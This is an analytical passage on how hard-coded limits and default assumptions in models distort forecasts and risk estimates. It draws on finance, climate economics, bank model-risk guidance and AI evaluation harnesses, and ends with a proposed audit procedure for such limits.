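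Forecasts based on records of Massachusetts homeowners showed a larger and more accurate rise in defaults. The records went back to a fall in house prices around 1990 and followed each owner instead of each loan. If an owner refinances twice and then defaults, a loan database shows two successes and one failure, while the ownership record shows one failure. The usual loan database therefore made borrowers look safer, even though the model itself set no limit on defaults.

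The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a model rejects falling prices, someone has to rewrite it, find data on past falls and check that the results make sense. If analysts have modelled the fall and consider it unlikely, it is more useful to challenge the probability, for example with house-price crashes in other periods and countries. Neither extending the range of the investment bank's model nor studying the loans more closely would have corrected its 5% estimate. The Atlanta Fed's *A Closer Look at Michael Lewis's The Big Short* (2010) points out that even Michael Burry, the most outspoken critic of subprime bonds, put most of his effort into reading their prospectuses, which gave little insight into where house prices would go.

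### UK pension funds in September 2022

Britain's pension-fund crisis shows what can happen when a test includes the right kind of shock but doesn't make it large enough. Many funds had borrowed money to buy more gilts (UK government bonds), whose value moves in line with the cost of paying future pensions. When gilt yields rise, gilt prices fall and lenders demand more collateral.

In 2018, the Bank of England assessed whether pension funds and other investors could meet demands for collateral if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point. In late September 2022, after the government announced large tax cuts, the yield on 30-year gilts rose by roughly 1.3 to 1.6 points within days, depending on the starting date. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the rise over four days was more than twice the largest since 2000. A test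 based on the largest previous four-day rise in that period would therefore also have been too mild.

The extra half point matters, for example, to a fund that invests £100 million of its own money and £200 million of borrowed money in gilts that lose about 20% of their value for each one-point rise in yields.

| Rise in yields | Loss on £300 million of gilts | Fund's own money left |
|---|---|---|
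| 1 point | £60 million | £40 million |
| 1.3 points | £78 million | £22 million |
| 1.6 points | £96 million | £4 million |

The fund passes the one-point test comfortably, but a 1.6-point shock almost wipes it out. A fixed shock also leaves out how the funds react. In 2022 they sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed yields up further and led to more demands for collateral. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts to stop this spiral.

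In March 2023, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that these funds be able to withstand a rise of at least about 2.5 points. The fund in the example could then hold no more than £200 million of gilts, because a 50% loss on them would use up its £100 million. The 2.5-point figure is still a fixed number, and a larger rise is possible, but regulators have published it and funds can work out how a larger rise would affect them. A fund can also calculate the rise that would ruin it, as in reverse stress testing.

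### Defaults and formulas in AI forecasts

AI forecasting tools usually let users change the main numbers, so the default values and formulas often matter more than strict limits. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023 with an online calculator, estimates how quickly AI could go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it. By default, it assumes that training an AI that can do all cognitive work would take $10^{36}$ computing operations with 2020 methods, and that reaching the 20% level would take 10,000 times fewer.

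The size of the gap strongly affects the answer. If effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) grew tenfold every year, AI would need four years to cross a 10,000-fold gap but only one year to cross a tenfold gap. Davidson's model is more complicated because AI speeds up its own progress. Even so, a user who leaves the gap at its default accepts a strong assumption about how sudden the change can be.

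A formula can exclude futures even when every input is adjustable. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a timelines model that extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

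months. However large $n$ becomes, the total never reaches $10d$. The table uses a first doubling of five months.

| Doublings needed | Increase in time horizon | Time if doublings speed up | Time at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 33 months | 50 months |
| 20 | About 1 million-fold | 44 months | 100 months |
| 30 | About 1 billion-fold | 48 months | 150 months |
| No limit | Infinite | 50 months | Never |

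If a sceptic makes the time horizon AI needs to replace human programmers a million times longer, from 10 doublings to 30, the date in this version moves back by only 15 months. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in June 2025 that the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. Progress may well speed up, and the model also included versions in which it doesn't. But someone who disagrees with this version has to change the 10% or the formula to move the date much. The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025.

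On the forecasting website Metaculus, questions about numbers and dates have a range, and each end of the range is either closed or open. If the upper end is closed, forecasters can't assign any probability to higher values. If it is open, they can state the probability of a higher value but not how much higher it might be.

Leaving the forecast range open-ended mostly solves the problem of excluded outcomes, but the mean still depends on the dates assigned to the open-ended part. Suppose forecasters give a 70% chance that some milestone will occur before 2100, with an average date of 2045 in those cases, and a 30% chance that it will occur later. An analyst who enters 2100 for all the later cases gets a mean of about 2061, and one who enters 2200 gets about 2091. The analyst should report the median, which is the same either way, or give the mean as "2061 or later".

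Cotra's 2020 model of when AI would transform the economy gave a total weight of 90% to six hypotheses about how much computation this would take. It left the other 10% for the possibility that none of those amounts would be enough. The model's probability that AI will transform the economy therefore can't exceed 90%, and readers can see that the 10% sets this limit.

### How an upper bound changes the mean and the 95th percentile

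A small simulation shows why checking one summary number is not enough. Suppose a tool forecasts how many times more AI agents there will be in ten years. It draws the number of doublings from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, and its code clips the draws at an upper bound. A negative draw means that the number of agents shrinks. The whole simulation is:

```
import numpy as np
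rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
doublings = rng.normal(5, 4, 10_000_000)
for bound in (10, 12, 15, 20, np.inf):
    growth = 2 ** np.minimum(doublings, bound)
    print(bound, growth.mean(), np.percentile(growth, 95))
```

The table gives the exact values that the results approach as the number of draws increases.

| Upper bound on doublings | Share of draws above it | Median growth | Mean growth | 95th percentile |
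|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6% | 32-fold | 204-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 12 | 4.0% | 32-fold | 393-fold | 3,060-fold |
| 15 | 0.6% | 32-fold | 790-fold | 3,060-fold |
| 20 | 0.009% | 32-fold | 1,342-fold | 3,060-fold |
| None | 0% | 32-fold | 1,494-fold | 3,060-fold |

Raising the bound from 10 to 12 triples the 95th percentile and nearly doubles the mean. Raising it from 12 to 20 more than triples the mean but leaves the 95th percentile unchanged, because fewer than 5% of the draws were above 12. Any bound of 12 or more is therefore harmless for a user who wants the 95th percentile, but a developer who tested the tool only on that percentile would miss how much the bound still affects the mean.

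The result also depends on how the code handles a draw above the bound. If it redraws instead of clipping, a bound of 12 gives a mean of 239 and a 95th percentile of about 1,360. The percentile changes as well as the mean because redrawing spreads the 4% of probability above the bound over the values below it.

### Weitzman's argument about where to stop

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that cutting off the worst outcomes can decide the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Because there is little evidence about extreme warming, the probability of an outcome may fall only slowly as the damage gets worse. Economists also commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these two assumptions, the expected value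 of protecting future consumption can be infinite. An analyst can get a finite answer by excluding the worst outcomes, but the answer then depends on where the cutoff is.

For a simplified example, let $c$ be future consumption as a share of today's, and let an extra dollar be worth $1/c^2$. There is a 99% chance that consumption stays the same ($c = 1$). There is a 1% chance of a catastrophe, after which $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between a floor $m$ and 1. The average value of an extra future dollar is then

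$$0.99 + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{m}.$$

| Lowest consumption the model allows | Value of an extra future dollar |
|---|---|
| 10% of today's | $1.09 |
| 1% | $1.99 |
| 0.1% | $10.99 |
| 0.01% | $100.99 |

Lowering the assumed floor on consumption from 1% to 0.1% of today's level makes protection more than five times as valuable, even though the chance of consumption falling below 1% is only about one in 10,000. An analyst could choose either floor without thinking of it as a decision about climate policy.

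William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the infinite result holds only if the probability of disaster falls slowly enough with severity and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition is doubtful because it implies that society should give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of total ruin, and people don't behave that way. Robert Pindyck similarly argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, the expected benefit is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify even more spending than a fat-tailed one.

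If an extra dollar in the example can never be worth more than $100, however poor people become, its average value is $1.18, even with no floor on consumption. If the limit is $10,000, the average is $2.98. Nordhaus and Pindyck therefore have a good answer to the infinity, but they replace a limit on how bad the outcome can be with a limit on how much people would pay to avoid it. The second limit is easier to debate because economists can compare it with what people actually pay to reduce risks to their lives, although those payments are little guide to what people would pay to prevent the end of civilisation.

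## What bank guidance on model risk asks for

Bank regulators have long advised banks on how to find and question the assumptions inside their models. In April 2011, a few years after the mortgage losses, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused quantitative models. The guidance, titled *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is known to bankers as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017, with technical changes, as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with a shorter document, SR 26-2, which no longer tells banks to test extreme inputs.

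### Testing a model at its boundaries

SR 11-7 divides a model into three parts: an input part that delivers data and assumptions, a processing part that turns them into estimates, and a reporting part that turns the estimates into information for the business. Under the guidance, banks should validate all three, so a validator would examine a range check on incoming data and the summary managers read, as well as the mathematics in between. An AI evaluation harness has much the same structure.

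Under the guidance, developers should test a model under a variety of conditions, including "scenarios that are outside the range of ordinary expectations". They should also try extreme inputs to find "any boundaries of model effectiveness". For example, if a bank's model estimates loan defaults from the unemployment rate and a programmer has capped the result at 12%, testing it with very high unemployment rates could reveal the cap.

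| Unemployment rate entered | Estimated share of loans that default |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% |
| 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 12.0% |
| 30% | 12.0% |

SR 11-7 also recommends testing small changes to inputs, called sensitivity analysis, but changing the input from 5% to 5.5% reveals nothing unusual. Only the last row exposes the cap. The test shows the bank that the cap exists and where it begins to matter. It doesn't prove that the cap is wrong, since unemployment of 30% would be higher than in the Great Depression.

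The guidance suggests that managers then respond to the boundary by changing the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. If a model works well only within a certain range, the bank should also monitor whether conditions are nearing the limits of that range. In the example, an alert at 15% unemployment would give staff time to act before the cap distorted any estimate. Interactive Brokers had such a warning about negative oil prices but did not finish its changes in time.

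SR 11-7 questions whether safety margins can substitute for this work, because picking an extreme point on a model's distribution may not be cautious if the distribution itself is wrong. Moody's had this problem when it scaled up the loss in its worst mortgage scenario, because the result still depended on how bad that scenario was.

### People who can get a model changed

The central idea of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which means critical review by independent experts who can get a model changed. Under the 2011 text, this requires incentives, competence and influence. An engineer who finds a harmful cap but can't persuade anyone to remove it has the incentives and competence but lacks the influence.

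People who use a model can offer useful criticism, but it isn't sufficient, because the FDIC text warns that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. An AI company has a similar incentive. Its staff would probably investigate a surprisingly high score on a test for dangerous skills, because the score could delay a release. They would have less reason to question a surprisingly low score, even if it was caused by a parser that couldn't read the answers.

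Under SR 11-7, validators assess whether a model's design makes sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what later happened. They should do some of this work before the model's first use and after any material change, and review each model at least once a year. The guidance describes validation as especially important in calm periods, when recent data contain few bad outcomes and estimates of risk can become too optimistic. It also asks banks to log every change to a model's code and to study the cases in which staff overruled the model, because frequent overrides suggest it needs revision.

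The guidance asks banks to keep an inventory of their models that lists each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions and last update, the people responsible for it, and how long it is expected to remain valid. Recording an expected end date would be useful for hard-coded limits. It could have prompted an earlier review at Citigroup, which left its loosened pandemic limit on price movements unreviewed for more than two years.

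The guidance applies the same principles to products from outside suppliers, including "parameter values" as well as complete models. Suppliers should disclose assumptions and limitations, and explain where the product could cause problems. If a bank can't see the code, it can still vary the inputs and compare the results with those of another model. A default setting in a software library is a kind of outside parameter value, so this advice would also apply to the 10-second boundary in Prometheus's client libraries. AI testers often have an advantage over banks here, because anyone can read the code of open-source tools such as Inspect and PyRIT.

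### What the 2026 revision kept and dropped

The replacement text in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is about a third as long as the original. It keeps most of the main ideas but far fewer of the instructions.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme inputs | Test them to find the model's boundaries | No instruction |
| Small changes in inputs | Test where appropriate | No instruction |
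| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and standing |
| Assumptions shared by several models | Part of the bank's overall model risk | Part of the bank's overall model risk |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Inventory | Detailed list of suggested contents | Enough information to understand the risks |
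| Outside suppliers | Validate their products and obtain test results | Validate their products and understand their design |

The new guidance, SR 26-2, does not use the word "extreme", but it still tells banks to understand a model's limitations and mentions "outlier analysis" as one way to compare outputs with real outcomes. Outlier analysis would help find a forecast that turned out badly wrong, but it would not reliably reveal a value that the software had rejected or clipped before anyone saw it.

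Reviewers normally examine one model at a time, so they can underestimate the risk of an assumption that many models share. If ten models assume that prices stay above zero, each review could treat the assumption as a minor limitation, but a negative price would break all ten models on the same day. An inventory that records assumptions as well as models would let a bank that finds the assumption in one model identify the other nine.

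The revision also sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this by saying that failure to follow the guidance "alone" will not lead to criticism, and a footnote in SR 26-2 confirms that regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The wording of the guidance still matters because, under an existing OCC rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, examiners may cite guidance to give examples of sound practice. An examiner can still ask a bank to test extreme inputs, but can no longer point to a sentence in current guidance that recommends it.

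### Software outside the definition

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as the calculations in many spreadsheets, and deterministic rule-based software that has no such theory behind its design or use.

Many hard-coded limits fit that description. A rule that rejects negative prices needs no statistical theory, and neither does one that replaces every severity score above 10 with a 10. If either rule is part of a statistical model, a validator would presumably examine it. If it is in a separate program that cleans the data first, the guidance may not cover it, although its effect on the estimate is the same. The 2011 text had no such exclusion, and it described spreadsheets and other programs built by users as particularly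 prone to model risk.

A cap that a statistician derived from decades of loss data clearly has theory behind it, so under this definition it is easier to bring within the guidance than a round number that a programmer guessed, even though the guess needs more checking.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It still covers other kinds of AI, such as a conventional statistical classifier that flags suspicious payments, but not a language model that does the same job. The agencies add that a bank's general risk management should determine the right controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Range checks and language models are therefore still subject to oversight, but each bank decides how closely to examine them.

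### Why the regulators wanted a less prescriptive text

The regulators wanted banks to match their effort to the risk. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC cites supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling over the past several years, and expects the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In a news release, the OCC (2026) presents the revision as the next step in a plan to reduce burdens on community banks, which are small local lenders. It had already told those banks that the earlier guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

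There are good reasons for this. A small bank gains little from a full annual review of a model that affects few decisions, and staff can end up treating a long list of recommended practices as a checklist to complete without much thought. However, SR 11-7 also let banks adjust their effort to a model's importance. Testing a few extreme inputs is one of the easiest checks, and the stated reasons don't explain why large banks should stop doing it for their most important models. The agencies probably dropped the instruction because they were shortening the whole guidance, not because they objected to it.

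The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. They planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, but do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Two weeks after the revision, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were relying on existing frameworks for AI and that she wanted regulators to assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", according to the ABA Banking Journal. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

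On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new official term for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems and has sixteen components, including testing, monitoring, suppliers and independent challenge. It creates no new requirements for banks.

The OCC (2026) framework suggests classifying AI systems by the consequences of failure, the authority people give them and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a one-line range check that can hide a large loss deserves attention, although SR 26-2 excludes it partly because it is simple.

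The November framework also comes closer than SR 26-2 to the 2011 instruction on extremes. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that monitoring may address "low-frequency events that could cause material harm" as well as average performance. But this monitoring takes place once a system is in use, whereas the 2011 instruction was for developers to look for a model's boundaries beforehand.

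### Rules and AI in British and Canadian guidance

Britain's guidance is broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs as well as numerical ones. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework to rule-based methods outside this definition if those methods are complex and materially affect business decisions.

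The British guidance, SS1/23, covers a rule only if it is both important and complex. That would include an elaborate set of lending rules but not necessarily a range check, since a rule that rejects negative prices can be extremely important without being complex. SS1/23 does not exclude AI, and it lets banks consider poor explainability and possible bias when they judge how complex a model is, which suits AI well.

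Canada's Guideline E-23 may cover even simple rules. The country's regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the current version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for insurers as well as banks. The guideline defines a model as the application of theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques to turn input data into results, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. A programmer's belief that no loss will exceed $1 million is arguably a judgmental assumption, so a cap based on it could count as a model even without statistical theory behind it.

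The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

| Software | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap inside a statistical model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Separate range check with no theory behind it | Not specifically addressed | Excluded | Considered if complex and important | Possibly covered |
| Generative AI | Not specifically addressed | Excluded | Covered if it meets the broad definition | Covered |

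If the definition of a model were broad enough to include every range check, a large bank could have many thousands of entries in its inventory, and validators would have less time for the important ones. The British approach limits the number of entries by considering how a method affects decisions, which seems the better test. The approach would work even better for hard-coded limits if it didn't also require the method to be complex.

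### How well this transfers to AI developers

AI developers can adopt much of this advice directly. They can keep an inventory, make someone responsible for each limit, validate reports as well as calculations, and test unusual inputs. They can also run an agent a thousand times under controlled conditions, whereas a bank can't repeat a financial crisis to check its model.

Comparing forecasts with real outcomes is much harder for AI safety tools than for bank models. SR 11-7 gives the example of value-at-risk, a forecast of the trading loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days. If that share is 1%, the bank should see about 2.5 such days in a year of 250 trading days. If the days are independent, a correct model would produce ten or more such days in only about one year in 4,000, so a bank can detect a badly wrong model within a year.

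Suppose an AI company estimates a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic accident, and the true chance is 10%. The probability of five years without an accident is 95% under the company's estimate and 59% under the true chance. Five accident-free years would therefore favour the company's estimate, though only by a factor of $0.95/0.59 \approx 1.6$. The company would need much longer to discover its error, unless an accident revealed it first.

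SR 11-7 partly addresses this problem in its advice on long-range forecasts. It advises banks to use early-warning measures and evaluations over shorter periods, in addition to eventually comparing forecasts with outcomes. AI developers could similarly compare the predicted and actual rates of minor incidents, which are more common than severe ones. In related work, Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of rare model behaviour on much larger sets of queries. However, accurate forecasts of minor incidents are weak evidence that forecasts of severe ones are accurate if a hard-coded limit affects only the severe ones.

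Annual reviews are also too slow for AI. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of the best models grows about sevenfold in a year. Models would reach a limit set at five times the current best result in about ten months, before the next annual review. The older advice to monitor whether a model is approaching its boundaries suits AI better than a fixed schedule. An evaluation team could review a limit whenever results reach, say, half of it, which would give about four months' notice at this pace.

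Effective challenge may be the hardest part to copy. Outside researchers often have the expertise and independence to find faults but lack the standing to get them corrected. After Liu found the ungraded conversations on Princeton HAL's leaderboard, for example, the maintainers added a note but left the archived scores unchanged. Inside a company, an evaluation team may have the standing but report to managers who want to release the model. Banks face this conflict too, so SR 11-7 recommends separating validators from developers and linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

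It is hard to tell how much the bank guidance has achieved, because failures become public but the errors validators catch usually don't, and many banks would have tested their models anyway. The case for borrowing its methods rests more on the reasoning behind each check than on evidence that banks with model risk programmes lose less money.

### The EU code and the White House accord

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets more specific expectations for AI evaluations. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could pose large-scale risks. The chapter asks developers for rigorous evaluations, with results that are free of methodological faults, hold outside the test, and can be reproduced by other people.

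Under the code, developers should also avoid under-elicitation, or failing to bring out what a model can do. It mentions adapting the computing power, tools and supporting software that a model uses during a test. A developer who kept a tight token limit when more tokens were still raising the success rate would have trouble meeting this standard. The code doesn't include a specific instruction to list caps on scores or count dropped samples, although the requirement for sound methods arguably covers both.

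With some exceptions, signatories must also arrange for qualified independent evaluators to test their models. They must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can expose a faulty parser, because anyone reading five correct answers marked wrong would notice. They are much less useful for detecting rare events. If 8 of 1,000 runs were severe, five random samples would have a 4% chance of including one, and no chance if the harness had dropped those runs. The code also asks for any other samples important for understanding a risk, but developers can provide those only if they have found them.

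In the United States, the main new commitments are in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which controls to check. If the standards cover evaluation software, they could ask companies to disclose the limits in it and let auditors test them, much as SR 11-7 asked banks to find the boundaries of their models.

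## How to audit a tool for hard-coded limits

The audit proposed below combines advice from software testing, bank regulation and the manuals of AI evaluation tools. It is not an existing standard, and there is evidence for the individual steps but not for the procedure as a whole.

| Step | What to do | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code, configuration, prompts and dashboards for limits | A list of places |
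| 2 | Enter each limit in a register | Its value, reason, owner, behaviour and review date |
| 3 | Feed in values at, just beyond and far beyond each limit | A table of inputs and outputs |
| 4 | Send an invented disaster through the whole tool | A note of where it disappeared or who noticed it |
| 5 | Count how often real results reach each limit | Hit counts |
| 6 | Recalculate the result with the limits moved, or put bounds on the affected cases | A corrected result or a range |
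| 7 | Change what happens at the limit | An error, a review queue or an "at least" |
| 8 | Ask independent reviewers to challenge what remains | Written objections and decisions |

In an invented example, a company runs an AI agent 2,000 times in a simulated office to test how it handles invoices and computer administration. A judge model reads each transcript and estimates the damage in dollars, and a dashboard shows the average per run. The company lets an agent work without human approval if this average is below $500. This agent passes with an average of $300.

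### Finding the limits and writing them down

An auditor can search Python code for terms such as `min`, `max`, `clip`, `timeout`, `limit` and `dropna`, for defaults such as `else 0`, and for `except` blocks that ignore an error. Prompts also contain limits, such as "from 1 to 5". Dashboards impose limits when they round numbers, fix the ends of axes or show only the first rows of a list.

A search for words misses limits that have no obvious name. The example harness reads the judge's estimate with these two lines:

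```
match = re.search(r"DAMAGE: \$(\d{1,6})\b", text)
damage = min(int(match[1]) if match else 0, 50_000)
```

Searching for `min` finds the cap of $50,000, and searching for `else 0` finds the default of zero. But few people would search for `{1,6}`, which limits the pattern to numbers of at most six digits. An estimate of $1,000,000 has seven digits, so the harness records no damage.

Pieces of code that look harmless separately can also cause failures when combined. The blog post *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes a failure at Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. A model's reply reached its token cap and stopped in the middle of a word or phrase. The parser repaired the fragment into a valid data structure with the wrong labels. None of those labels matched the ones used in the next piece of code, which gave every item a score of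 zero. The user received an empty report, but the dashboard looked normal. Within three days, the same kind of failure appeared in two other parts of the tool. An auditor who finds one such combination should look for others.

Dropped rows are easier to find because the auditor can compare the number of input rows with the number of output rows. According to *Troubleshooting*, a page in one data-extraction tool's manual, a function returns fewer rows than it received if part of the data keeps failing, and it raises no error.

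Following *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guide for Inspect Evals (a public collection of tests that run in Inspect), makes hard-coded limits easier to find. It advises programmers to name any number that appears three or more times or whose meaning is unclear, and to put default values in the code that users see instead of in low-level functions. It also warns against the Python check `if not foo`, which treats an empty list the same as missing data.

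The register for the example has five entries.

| Limit | Value | Reason | Owner | What happens at the limit | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 1 million | Stops agents that get stuck | Test team | The run ends and the judge estimates the damage so far | When 5% of runs reach it |
| Crashed runs | 5% of runs | Allows for network failures | Test team | The harness drops the run | March 2027 |
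| Length of damage estimate | 6 digits | Unknown | Nobody | The harness records $0 | None |
| Damage per run | $50,000 | "No run will cost more" | An engineer who has left | The harness clips the estimate but logs the original text | None |
| Top of chart | $10,000 | Keeps ordinary runs readable | Dashboard team | The chart omits the run | June 2027 |

The entry for six-digit estimates was missing until the tests in step 3 revealed it. "Unknown" and "Nobody" are useful entries because they show which limits no one is looking after. It is better to admit that nobody knows the reason for a limit than to invent a plausible one years later, as staff may be tempted to do.

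A register of hard-coded limits goes out of date as soon as someone changes a limit in the code without updating the register. An automated test can compare the register with the code and report any difference. The closest precedent for such a register is the inventory that banks keep of their models.

### Testing at, just beyond and far beyond a limit

Boundary-value testing checks a program at the edges of the ranges it is supposed to treat differently, where programmers make many of their mistakes. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, explain the method as taught by an international body that certifies software testers. Their example is a login name that must have 6 to 15 characters:

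1. Identify the possible values, which here are all lengths from 0 upwards.
2. Divide them into ranges that the program should treat alike: 0–5 (too short), 6–15 (valid) and 16 or more (too long).
3. Find the lowest and highest value of each range. These are 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16, because the last range has no highest value.
4. Test each of these values and its neighbour in the next range. In a stricter version, test the neighbours on both sides.
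5. Remove duplicates, which leaves five lengths in the basic version and ten in the stricter one.
6. Write a test for each length, with the result the program should give.

The basic version can miss a fault. If a programmer writes "length = 5" instead of "length ≤ 5" as the rule for names that are too short, tests with 5 and 6 pass, but a test with 4 fails and reveals the mistake. Hamburg and Roman list ten ways to choose the wrong comparison sign for the lower end of the valid range. The basic version detects eight, and the stricter version detects all ten.

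This method checks whether a limit is where the specification puts it, but an auditor also wants to know whether the limit should exist. The longest login name in the stricter version has 17 characters, so the test wouldn't show what happens with a million. Hamburg and Roman also consider impossible inputs, such as a negative length, usually outside the scope of testing. Before 2020, a tester could reasonably have put negative oil prices in that category.

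An audit therefore needs values far beyond the limit as well. In the example, they reveal the missing register entry.

| Judge's estimate | Damage recorded |
|---|---|
| $49,999 | $49,999 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $50,001 | $50,000 |
| $999,999 | $50,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $10,000,000 | $0 |

When the true damage is one dollar above the cap, the recorded damage is wrong by only a dollar, and a dashboard that rounds to the nearest thousand would hide the error. Hamburg and Roman describe a similar problem with a trading fee of 1% and a minimum of €1. At €100.00 and €100.01, the 1% rate and the minimum both give a fee of €1 after rounding, so a test at those values can't show which one the program applied. They recommend testing at €99.49 and €100.50, where the results differ.

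Property-based testing generates the inputs automatically. With Hypothesis, a testing library for Python, programmers write a test that should pass for every input in some range, and the library chooses inputs from it, including unusual ones. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) divides such a test into a generator, which produces inputs, and an oracle, which checks each result. For a function $f$ and a property $P$, the test samples inputs to check the statement

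$$\forall x \in X:\ \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)),$$

which means that the property holds for every input $x$ that meets the precondition. A useful property for an audit is that more damage always gives a higher recorded value:

```
from hypothesis import example, given, strategies as st

@example(damage=999_999, extra=1)
@given(damage=st.integers(min_value=0), extra=st.integers(min_value=1))
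def test_more_damage_scores_higher(damage, extra):
    low = record(f"DAMAGE: ${damage}")
    high = record(f"DAMAGE: ${damage + extra}")
    assert high > low
```

Here `record` stands for the harness's two lines. The test fails on its first input, because $999,999 becomes $50,000 and $1,000,000 becomes $0. An auditor can specify important values with `@example`, and Hypothesis runs them before any it generates.

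This kind of test can miss a hard-coded limit if its precondition is too narrow. If the programmer leaves out the `@example` line and adds an upper bound of 25,000 to both generated numbers, their sum never exceeds $50,000 and the test always passes, because the same assumption about what can happen is built into both the generator and the harness. Bounds on decimal numbers can cause a similar problem. According to Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference*, the generator can produce infinity and "not a number" by default, but setting both a lower and an upper bound rules out both values. An auditor should therefore check the ranges in existing tests before relying on a passing result.

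AI agents can now write many of these tests. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes running an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent found, for example, that the widely used library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that allows only non-negative ones, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. The researchers judged 56% of 50 sampled bug reports valid.

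Such an agent needs different instructions for an audit. Maaz and colleagues told theirs to learn the expected inputs from the code that calls a function, and to test only properties that the code is claimed to have. A prompt in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) goes further, with the example that if all callers check the input first, "testing unvalidated input is a false alarm". These rules reduce false bug reports, but an agent that follows them will probably treat a range check as proof that larger values can't occur, when the auditor wants it to question the check.

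### An invented disaster and reverse stress testing

In step 4, the tester runs one extreme case through the whole tool. In the example, the tester writes a transcript in which the agent pays $10 million to a fraudster and gives it to the judge model. The parser rejects the judge's estimate, and the harness records $0. After the tester fixes the parser, the cap reduces the recorded damage to $50,000. After the tester removes the cap, the case is above the top of the chart. Each limit hides the ones after it, so the tester has to repeat the test after every repair.

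Inspect Evals recommends a related check, a "gold solver" that gives known correct answers to confirm that the scoring works. An invented disaster can confirm that the tool also handles the worst results. It can test whether people notice them too, if someone who normally reads the dashboard isn't told about the exercise and later describes what they saw. At Citigroup, an automated check would have found the important warning in the list, but the trader never scrolled down to it. One manager has to know about the exercise, and the invented case needs a label so that staff can remove it from the statistics afterwards.

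A single test case checks only one path through the tool. The tool could drop a crash, a very long transcript and a judge model's refusal to answer at different points. Testers who know the tool well may also invent only disasters that it can handle.

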